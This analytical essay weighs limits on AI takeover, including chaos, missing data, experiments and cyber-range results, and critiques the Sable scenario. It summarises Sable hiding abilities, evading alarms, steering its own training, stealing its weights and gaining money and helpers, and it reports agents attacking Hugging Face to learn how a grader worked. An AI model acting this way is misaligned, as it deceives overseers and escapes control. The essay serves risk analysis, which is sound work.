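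Evidence on this is thin. In 2022 a contest inspired by the story, *Contest An Alien Message*, asked readers to work out what an unlabelled binary file contained. They had two weeks but needed only two days, according to *Alien Message Contest Solution*. The file held numbers generated by a short mathematical rule. One participant was disappointed by the trivial encoding, a standard number format that any programmer might try. The contest shows that people can recover a simple rule from clean data when they already know the usual number formats. It provides little evidence about messy data and none about AI.

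Counting bits at least shows how much information an agent would lack. Suppose that a trillion designs for a machine seem possible at first, that only one works, and that everything ever published rules out all but a thousand. The agent then has about 30 of the 40 bits it needs. Thinking harder won't supply the other ten, so it must either find a plan that succeeds whichever of the thousand designs works or make new observations. How fast it could make them is a separate question about experiment and practice.

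### Twelve bounces

An agent that knew every law of nature would still have to predict the effects of its actions. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence that obeys the laws of physics, even one with unlimited computing power. Their essay opens an investigation by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

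The argument depends on chaotic systems, in which a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages. The physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the entire future from the exact state of the world. Heninger and Johnson reply that nobody has the exact state, because every instrument has finite precision and quantum mechanics would set a limit even with perfect instruments.

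The worked example comes from Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*. Picture a flat, frictionless table with three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. A ball bounces between them, and the player wants to keep it there. Compare two paths that start almost together:

1. The paths are parallel and a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. The difference is at least *d*/*R*.
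2. A ball leaves a surface at the angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference. The paths now diverge by at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. By the time the ball has travelled the distance *L* to the next disk, the paths are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With these measurements, that is 5*d*.

So the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If the player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is at least 5^12 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

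Better instruments help surprisingly little. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so a measurement a thousand times more precise adds only about four bounces to the prediction (5^4 is 625 and 5^5 is 3,125). Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces. An agent with a million times that precision can track it for twelve. Each bounce uses up about 2.3 bits of what the player knew about the ball's position, and atomic precision provides only about 28 bits, so extra intelligence can't extend the prediction any further.

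Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that an agent can still predict averages and typical behaviour in simpler chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they say it is an open question how much the chaos seen in single neurons affects what a person does. In the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader pointed out that many people are already good at manipulating others without predicting anyone's brain activity.

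Another reader, commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, applied its argument to everything an AI could read. In the reader's invented example, published studies suggest that eating spinach causes some illness in 50% of people, give or take 20 points. By going through every paper, blog and shopping receipt, a superintelligence might narrow the range to 56–68%, but it would need new measurements to narrow it further. The reply was that each field has its own limit and nobody knows where it lies. An AI that cannot predict which of two human professionals will win a game of Go can still learn to play better than either of them. The first reader objected that Go has fixed rules and players can see the whole board, which is a reasonable doubt. But the reply is right that uncertainty about one outcome needn't stop an agent from becoming very good at getting what it wants.

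### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger concludes that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. This is the weakest step in his argument, and his own essay contains a counterexample. Professional pinball players avoid the disks by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. One commenter quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball.

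A long comment under the essay explains what went wrong. Predicting a system is different from controlling it, and an agent that can act quickly or forcefully can control it with worse predictions. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after each bounce and knew its position to within a tenth of a millimetre. By the next disk the error would grow to half a millimetre, and the player would correct it back to a tenth. In Heninger's simplified model, this could go on forever with measurements a million times coarser than an atom. Each bounce destroys about 2.3 bits of information, which the player has to replace by measuring again. The comment's real example is the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which is extremely chaotic but is held in place by systems that are very fast without being very smart.

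The same commenter lists ways to get a high score without playing well, such as paying a professional, dragging the ball around with a magnet or opening the back of the machine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for this kind of shortcut. They seem to have attacked it mainly to find out how a grader worked. An agent can also choose a plan that doesn't depend on the unpredictable part, as people do when they build roofs that work in any weather. If chaos made effective planning impossible, humans couldn't plan effectively either.

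Steering is limited by how easily an agent can change course. The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, found that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones when decision-makers can adjust as they go. The American Economic Association's summary contrasts these decision-makers with farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and can't swap it two months later if the weather turns, so a reliable forecast is worth much more to them.

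Steering a chaotic system also requires continued contact, as one reader of Heninger and Johnson pointed out, because the system stops doing what the agent wants once contact ends. If a person's mind is chaotic, a few weeks away from all screens might undo an AI's influence. Opponents can steer the system too. If they react faster than the agent, they can cancel out its interventions with much less intelligence than it has. They can also become harder to predict by making some decisions at random.

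Chaos limits how far ahead an agent can predict, however long it thinks, but this need not limit its power as long as it can keep observing and correcting. The success of a takeover therefore depends heavily on whether the plan allows corrections. An agent that gathers influence step by step can work with short forecasts, although every correction gives people another chance to notice what it is doing. An agent that tries to take over in a single step would avoid that exposure, but it would have to get right in advance everything it could not fix afterwards, including how millions of frightened people would respond.

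## What can be learned only through experiment and practice

An agent that corrects its plan along the way has to keep collecting information, and existing data can lack what it needs for three reasons. Someone opening a restaurant could read every published cookbook and still face all three. Nobody has measured how long the new sauce keeps in the fridge. Many people have described how to run a kitchen on a busy Saturday, but hardly anyone has recorded every decision and its result over a whole evening. Even the neighbours don't know whether they will pay for the food until they see the menu.

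So some facts haven't been measured, some skills exist in writing only as descriptions, and some preferences don't exist until people choose. An AI agent would have to run an experiment to get the sauce data, practise the kitchen work or watch people do it, and open the restaurant to learn what the neighbours want.

### Reed's argument for practice

Many forecasters expect that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, a data centre full of them could become superhuman at nearly everything within about a year, with little outside contact. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI research may soon be automatic and denies that the rest follows. His argument has five steps:

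1. Most skills take practice.
2. For most skills, AI companies don't have data that a model could practise on.
3. Learning more from each example won't help, because for most tasks the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulated data won't help either. The AI researchers couldn't tell whether they were improving at a task they don't yet understand, and some of the data come only from a market.
5. So, for most fields outside coding, the data will appear only as AI systems go to work throughout the economy.

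The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an isolated AI would improve its test scores and mistake this for general ability. He warns that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly. He doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, but he expects it to arrive later and more publicly than in most forecasts.

For the first step, Reed points to how uneven AI abilities are. Models that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam could not practise law and lost at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. By its account, one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one failure observed in a leading model. If practice at one task carried over well to others, there would be little reason to pay for this. Reed admits he may be wrong about how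 well such training generalises. His evidence concerns present training methods, so he must also assume that automated researchers won't find a better one.

The second step depends on the difference between text about a task and a record of the task being done. They are the same in coding, because the text of a program is the product, but not in most other work. Reed compares training language models to using only chess commentary to teach AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes fluent advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed concedes that this step is partly a guess.

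#### Learning more from less

People learn many skills from far fewer examples than AI models need, but Reed doubts that better algorithms will close the gap. Reed argues that most past gains came from better data, and that even a thousandfold improvement in algorithms is useless if there is no relevant data.

The arithmetic is right, but the amount of data is rarely zero. Courts publish trial transcripts, parliaments publish their debates, and lawsuits have made whole archives of company email public. Efficient learning also matters most when practice is scarce. An agent that needs 10,000 negotiations to become good at negotiating must work for many customers, while one that needs ten could get them in two weeks. Better algorithms could therefore greatly reduce the deployment that the fifth step requires, though they wouldn't remove the need for practice.

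#### Simulation and the Hayekian point

Reed's first objection to simulation is that the AI would have to grade itself. He reports that on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. Grading would be far harder for a skill such as winning a presidential election. The objection is good where success is hard to define, but poor for chess or for a machine whose physics is well known.

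Reed's own analogy is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes around twelve hours. He plans for weeks before each game and finds that his predictions are worthless within five minutes. The game has fixed rules, so a computer could become very good at it by playing itself millions of times. But it couldn't learn that way how Reed's friends behave when he betrays them.

That is closer to Reed's second objection. He calls it Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he credits Ludwig von Mises in a footnote with making the point first. Millions of people reveal what is good by what they choose to buy. Reed says this information doesn't exist anywhere until they choose, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would have nothing to copy.

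This argument is persuasive about business but weaker as a limit on takeover, because an agent that wants to dominate people needn't know what they would like best, just as a burglar needs to know when a family is asleep but not its taste in furniture. Still, soldiers and officials who received an unprecedented order would also have to decide on the spot whether to obey, and the agent couldn't find their decision in existing records.

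#### Learning on arrival, and hiring

An agent might not need to know everything before it leaves the data centre if it could learn fast enough once outside. Reed doubts that anyone could design such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on, and adds that evolution had them. But evolution supports his critics at least as much, because it never tested our ancestors on calculus or flying aircraft, and people learn both in a few years. We do not know whether a learner trained on games, software and mathematics would adapt as well to politics. It would still need some attempts at politics, and elections are years apart.

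Reed also considers an AI company that builds its own factories and pays workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this may well happen, but that its cost would make the pace of progress depend on the company's dealings in the real economy. It is cheaper for an agent with money to pay people who already have the skill than to learn it itself.

After these rebuttals, Reed's conclusion holds in a weaker form. An agent needs contact with the things and people it wants to influence, but it may need much less contact than it would get from being deployed throughout the economy. The sealed data centre is also an unusual case, since AI companies already sell their models to the public and learn from how customers use them.

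### How long the world takes

How much time this contact would cost is the subject of an essay from 2024 by the head of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines millions of AI instances, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He borrows a question from economics: when intelligence is plentiful, what else runs short? An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots. His list of what might run short has five items:

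- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and people take time to reply.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so extra intelligence barely extends a forecast.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

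Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with new experiments on cells. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year. He is optimistic mainly because many discoveries could have been made earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei acknowledges that all of this is guesswork, and he runs a company that sells AI.

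The human constraints would affect a hostile agent differently. Amodei assumes an AI that doesn't want to break laws or harm anyone, and sets hostile ones aside. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two might have been enough. An agent that ignored regulators could save those seven months, but the cells in its experiments wouldn't grow any faster. It would also have to hide its work from every law-abiding supplier and laboratory.

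#### A worked example

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/*s*)

If a project takes nine years of thinking and one year of experiments, an AI that thinks ten times as fast would finish it about 5.3 times as fast. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish it about 9.2 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would go only ten times as fast, because the year of experiments would remain. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

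Parallel experiments change the result. Let the year consist of twelve experiments that last a month each, and let thinking take no time:

| How the twelve experiments run | Time for the project | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 12 months | 10 times |
| Four rounds of three | 4 months | 30 times |
| All at once | 1 month | 120 times |

How far down the table an agent can get depends on whether it needs one result to design the next experiment. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them in parallel. Experiments within a single project usually depend on one another more, and if each of the twelve builds on the one before, adding laboratories doesn't speed them up.

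The tenfold limit also assumes that the AI needs the same experiments as people. If it chose experiments well enough to need only six, the limit for experiments run in sequence would double to twentyfold.

Running tests in parallel is faster but harder to hide. If an agent has narrowed a design down to a thousand candidates and needs a month to build and test each, one workshop would need up to 83 years. A thousand workshops would need a month, but hiring that many would make the agent conspicuous.

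### Mathematics

An agent can practise mathematics as fast as it can think, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check every step. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an unreleased system about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for some 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, and according to the proof, it can.

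According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related problem, and then roughly 10,000 worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step.

On 8 September, the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. But International Business Times noted that no one had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. A Lean check is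 strong evidence that no step is faulty, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

How much the system owed to people is in dispute. Experts had sensed that a solution was close, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that two researchers had solved a related problem. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, mentions further rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of all allegations. Even on the account that gives the system the least credit, nobody had to measure anything to produce the proof.

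The result also fits Reed's picture rather well, since in mathematics, as in coding, the work consists of producing text. The proof apparently passes the computer's check, but the mathematicians who spoke to NPR had learned very little from its 166 pages. Only readers can show whether a proof is useful to them, even when a program can check that it is valid.

### Laboratory science

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come from fields where checking is fairly quick. The company's results in biology show what happens when checking is slower.

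#### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced an enzyme system that Claude had found "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours and narrowed more than 200,000 such enzymes to 20 candidates, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. One agent noticed a strange repeating pattern beside one of the genes. Human scientists did all the laboratory work that followed.

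Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he had put drafts of it into his private Claude account. Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic took his work deliberately and says he could not prove it. He suggests that either his material somehow reached the model in training or people gave the search more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" implies. He finds the second explanation more plausible.

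Anthropic accepts that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. The company's narrower claim, reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, is that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system, including the repeats. Mestre's account challenges that claim too.

Claude's search would be good evidence for the power of inference if, as Anthropic says, it found something in existing data that everyone else had missed, but much weaker evidence if Mestre is right. Neither side knows from the search alone what the system does. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues found in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active while the virus infects a bacterium. The repeats' function is still unknown, and finding it will take slow laboratory work.

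#### Designs that mostly fail

Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to design small proteins that stick to chosen target proteins, a common first step towards a drug. Two outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic gives 10–15% as the typical success rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the figures come from the company and have not been peer reviewed.

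Better thinking here reduced the number of experiments needed per success, as in the example with six experiments instead of twelve, but experiments were still necessary. Almost three quarters of the designs failed, and Claude could not tell in advance which ones would. Its design sessions lasted one or two days, while laboratory tests of such designs still take weeks.

The project also complicates Reed's second step. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes putting the working knowledge of a design campaign into a single long prompt. Claude then did at least as well as many experts, so a written description was enough for this skill. But Claude relied on specialised protein models trained on decades of measurements.

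#### Laboratories for hire

An AI agent without a body can now order physical experiments. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robot-run laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to find a cheaper way to make a glowing protein. After two months and more than 36,000 tests, the cost was about 40% below an earlier benchmark.

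GPT-5 needed about an hour per cycle to analyse results and propose new tests, and thousands of tests ran in parallel, but the work still took two months. The researchers had also picked an easy case, because a glowing protein can be measured quickly and clearly. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened its robots to outside customers, from $39 a run. Adaptyv, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's proteins, accepts orders from both AI agents and people.

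Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told Scripps News that robots aren't close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

AI advice might enable unskilled people to do the physical work that an AI cannot do itself. A randomised trial tested whether mid-2025 language models helped 153 novices work in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological material. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of those with a model succeeded (about four people), against 6.6% of those without (about five). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it did not test later models or skilled staff.

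### Whether anyone would notice

Missing data would stop an agent if its plan had to work the first time and depended on a fact that nobody has measured. It would only slow most other plans, by an amount that depends on the field. The delay is close to nothing in mathematics, weeks for a protein, and decades for a drug against ageing if someone has to wait to see whether people live longer.

For people who want to prevent a takeover, the delay may matter less than the chance to notice what an agent is doing, because experiments, hired staff and practice all expose its activity to others. For example, GPT-5 once included too many ingredients to fit in a test and specified a negative amount of water. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and adjusted the volume.

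They saw it because the instruction was impossible to follow. A harmful project split into sensible orders to different laboratories would be much harder to spot. Reed calls the need for deployment "great news", and it does give people more time. But a hostile agent could get the practice it needs to become an expert negotiator or manager by doing exactly what its customers pay it to do, and nobody would have a reason to object.

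The takeover itself is harder to practise. An agent could rehearse hacking, persuasion and logistics separately, in ordinary work or in simulations. But it could find out how a real government responds to all of them at once only by attempting a takeover, and if the attempt failed, people would be expecting the next one.

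## How one agent could turn ability into control

An agent that knew everything needed for a takeover would still start as software on someone else's computers. It would need more than intelligence to gain control of the world. People often use the word "intelligence" for three different things. In the narrow sense, intelligence is how well an agent learns, reasons and finds ways to reach its goals. A capability is something it can do, such as break into a network. Power is how far it can change the world when others want to stop it. A brilliant general in prison has intelligence and capability but, without an army, little power.

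An agent turns intelligence into capability through data and practice. That capability gives it power only when it has machines, money or people who do as it asks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rest much of their case against takeover scenarios on this distinction between capability and power. They point out that people today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. They conclude that society can let AI systems become more capable and still limit their power, for example by restricting what a system may do without approval.

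Intelligence did produce those tools, though. Millions of people took thousands of years to make them, but Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could get equivalent ones quickly and without human help.

### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of arguments published in June 2022, Yudkowsky argues that AI can exceed human ability. His first example is AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He then claims that a powerful enough AI with a reasonably wide channel to the world, such as an internet connection, would easily acquire overwhelming capabilities that don't depend on human industry. In his example, the AI places ordinary commercial orders, gets someone who doesn't know who the client is to do a little laboratory work, and so builds microscopic machines that copy themselves and kill everyone at once.

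People can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he expects no second chance if the first system able to kill everyone has a serious mistake in its goals. He calls running that system the "first critical try".

Critics used to object that even a superintelligence would need a planet-sized computer to work out how proteins fold. Yudkowsky notes that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its success is a fair warning against relying on a single technical obstacle. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of measured proteins, and nobody has a similar collection of self-copying machines. Almost three quarters of Claude's protein designs, which are far simpler than such machines, failed in the laboratory.

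Yudkowsky writes that people who used an AI to destroy all the world's AI chips wouldn't get a thousand failed attempts, because others would notice. The same limit would apply to a hostile AI attempting a takeover. He would presumably reply that any mind able to build the machines needed for a takeover must already be good at tasks it has never practised.

### Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares present the argument as a story. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on. According to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with AI in Context's own retelling, Sable runs on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours. It thinks in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of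 words, and produces more than a trillion of them. At one word per vector, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and has tested its safeguards on earlier models. But Sable comes to think in terms so new that one of the alarms never goes off. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but doesn't because the proof would attract attention. It also arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen its plans. After Galvanic releases a version to customers, copies contact one another, steal the model's weights and set up a copy that nobody is watching.

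Sable then gathers money, computers and human helpers, and quietly sabotages Galvanic's competitors. Eventually it starts a pandemic. People give it more and more computing power to look for cures, and put AI to work throughout the economy to make up for lost labour. Sable uses all this to turn itself into a superintelligence with its own industry, at which point it no longer needs people, and they die.

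Each stage supplies something that an agent without a body or a bank account would lack:

| What the agent needs | How Sable gets it | Who could refuse or interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Steals its weights, rents computers, later receives more as a gift | Security teams and data-centre operators |
| Money | Theft | Banks, exchanges and the owners |
| Human helpers | Deception and devotion | The helpers themselves |
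| Physical means | Laboratories and automated factories | Suppliers, technicians and regulators |
| Independence from human industry | Robots or self-copying machines | Until it has them, everyone who keeps the power on |

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that their story about Sable isn't a prediction. They add in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they picked an especially slow and comprehensible version. AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, removed several features that current systems lack. Its Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context thinks more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough. However, its version requires the separate copies to share a goal and coordinate, which the book's Sable doesn't have to do because it is one mind from the start.

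### Breaking in and staying in

The most direct evidence about the first need comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May AISI reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. That version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

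With only ten attempts, a gap at least this large on the first range would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The second range is better evidence of progress.

Small changes in a model's reliability at each step can greatly change how often it completes a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that completes the attack 30% of the time must succeed at about 96.3% of individual steps, because 0.963³² is roughly 0.3. Raising that per-step rate by about two percentage points, to 98.4%, doubles the completion rate to 60%.

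A small chance of detection at each step would also add up over a long attack. AISI acknowledges that these ranges have no active defenders. They also lack common defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. The networks are small, and the attacker starts with access to them. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 steps would be 0.95³², or 19%, so the 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance at each step, it would fall to 43%. Nobody knows the real figures, and AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It plans to build ranges with active defenders.

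A 12% success rate would be enough for many criminals. An agent that attacked twenty such networks would have a better than 90% chance of taking over at least one, but it would also get caught in most of the attacks. Getting caught is a much bigger problem for an agent whose plan depends on nobody knowing it exists than it is for a criminal.

The ranges test what a model can do on request. AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports. But in several other tests in 2026, agents took actions nobody had authorised, including the attack on Hugging Face.

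Breaking into a computer is also easier than keeping a copy of a model running on it. AISI has separately tested self-replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to new machines and keep the copies running. Success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that this doesn't show models could replicate under real conditions. A model can also have a high average score while lacking a skill that replication requires. If replication took five stages and a model always passed three and always failed the other two, it would score 60% and never replicate. Even a successful copy of a large model needs costly hardware, and the hardware's owner may notice the extra electricity use.

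### Money, helpers and laboratories

There is some everyday evidence that an agent could raise money and find helpers. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, mentions AI agents that have run vending machines, organised events and persuaded people to give them large sums. They weren't good at it, but companies are spending billions of dollars to improve them. Chatbots have also led some users to believe they had made breakthroughs in physics. The persuasion experiments discussed later suggest how far such influence might reach.

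The reviewer finds it obvious that a superintelligence could defeat us, and compares humanity to small children who plan to lock their parents in a bedroom and eat all the ice cream. The children don't know what it would take to hold an adult, or which clues will give them away. The analogy works well for planning but is misleading about power, because the parents also start out with the money, the car keys and the law on their side.

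*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern military. The modern military would win because it arrives with its weapons. A newly trained AI is in the position of a modern officer who arrives in 1825 with nothing but a good memory and has to spend years persuading people to build steelworks and chemical plants.

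The reviewer's better argument is that people may carelessly give the AI what it needs to gain power, regardless of its intelligence. Many people already run AI-written code on their computers without checking it, so even a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence might fail because nobody followed it.

Kraus argues that people could have stopped Sable at several points in the story. Galvanic could have treated Sable's strange new way of thinking as a warning and guarded the weights better. Laboratories could have tightened their security, and cheap AI monitors could have read everything Sable wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they suggest that governments could make DNA synthesis laboratories check their orders and could greatly improve internet security.

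Kraus also complains that the people in the story are too passive. Galvanic does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. The last of these is hard to believe, but the first two are less far-fetched than they were in 2025, given that OpenAI missed a warning sign before the Hugging Face attack.

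### Planning for years

Sable's plan has to work for years, and people would stop it if they knew about it. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that AI has the smallest advantage in long-term plans like this. AI does best at short tasks, where it can process a lot of information and quickly find out whether it was right. Over longer periods, luck and other people's reactions matter more, so extra computation helps less. In their view, people who use AI tools for short tasks could therefore compete with an AI that makes long-term plans. Running a company or a country also seems to reward exceptional intelligence less than science does.

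The reply to the pinball argument also applies here, since an agent doesn't need to foresee everything if it can keep correcting its course. Sable does this constantly. AI systems can also work for much longer than they could in 2022. OpenAI's 10,000 agents, for example, spent 88 hours on one theorem. But nobody was trying to stop those agents, and the fluid equations they were working on didn't change in response to their progress. There is still little evidence about how well AI carries out long plans against opponents.

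Barak and Edelman's argument depends more on whether people can trust their tools. A government that used copies of Sable to investigate Sable would have no advantage.

### One story, many routes

Several reviewers think the book takes for granted that one AI will get far ahead. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, observes that the book gives two sentences in its introduction to a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, although much of its later argument depends on such a jump. If AI improves continuously, people can learn from earlier systems and will have more than one try. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump, and Collier wasn't convinced. The Argument also says the weakest part of the case is the possibility of a company stumbling into superintelligence overnight.

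*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* defends that choice by arguing that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each basically alone in their class when they came out. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nearly identical systems can have very different effects. In a nuclear reaction where each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 130 after a hundred rounds, while at 1.02 they multiply to about 7,200. The example shows how much a small difference matters when a process feeds on itself, but it can't show that AI development is such a process or that rivals wouldn't catch up.

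*Why did you pick this setup?* replies more broadly that no particular story has to be right, because an outcome is easy to predict when almost every path leads to it. One of its alternatives involves no breakthrough. AI spreads slowly through the economy and people patch its faults until, on an ordinary day, the world passes the point at which AIs that coordinated could push humanity aside. Karnofsky's population argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes another route.

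A takeover needs only one route to work, so having many routes can make up for each being unlikely. Suppose a route has five links, each with a 50% chance of holding. The whole route then has a 1/32 chance of working, or about 3%. If there were a hundred such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one works would be 96%.

But the routes in these stories share requirements. Nearly all of them need computing power that people won't switch off, and all the ones that end in extinction need a way to keep the machines running afterwards, at least if the AI is to survive. If every route has the same two requirements, and each independently has a 50% chance of being met, the total probability of a takeover can't exceed 25%, however many routes there are. People who want to prevent a takeover should therefore put most of their effort into the shared requirements.

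#### Is the claim unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare the book's method to theology. They work at Mechanize, a company that helps train AI models, so they have a stake in the answer. They mainly dispute the claim that training will give AIs alien goals. They object that this theory predicts disaster from future systems but makes no testable predictions about present ones, and that its supporters declare every new observation compatible with it.

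They also reject the sharp line between an AI too weak to resist people and one too strong to stop. They say Microsoft is somewhere in between, since nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't take over the world. They argue that AI systems would pass through the same middle range, where people could find and fix problems. This assumes that the problems would be visible at that stage. Sable's decision to withhold its proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how they might not be.

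A commenter on the essay replied that it is silly to demand data about things only more capable systems could do, because an argument can be sound before anyone has tested its conclusion. This is a reasonable defence of the argument but doesn't fully answer the charge. Only the catastrophe itself would decisively confirm the claim that some route exists, and the claim is almost impossible to refute, because ruling out one route leaves all the routes that nobody has thought of.

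But the individual links can be tested. If new models kept getting better at science and programming but still failed against defended networks, the first link would look weaker. If agents stole money or computers but always lost them within days, that would count against the next link. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer the charge by saying which such results would make them less confident. Instead, they invite doubters to write a similarly detailed story of how everything goes, and warn that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Like Sable's story, a convincing optimistic one would show only that its outcome is possible.

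### How long an agent would need people

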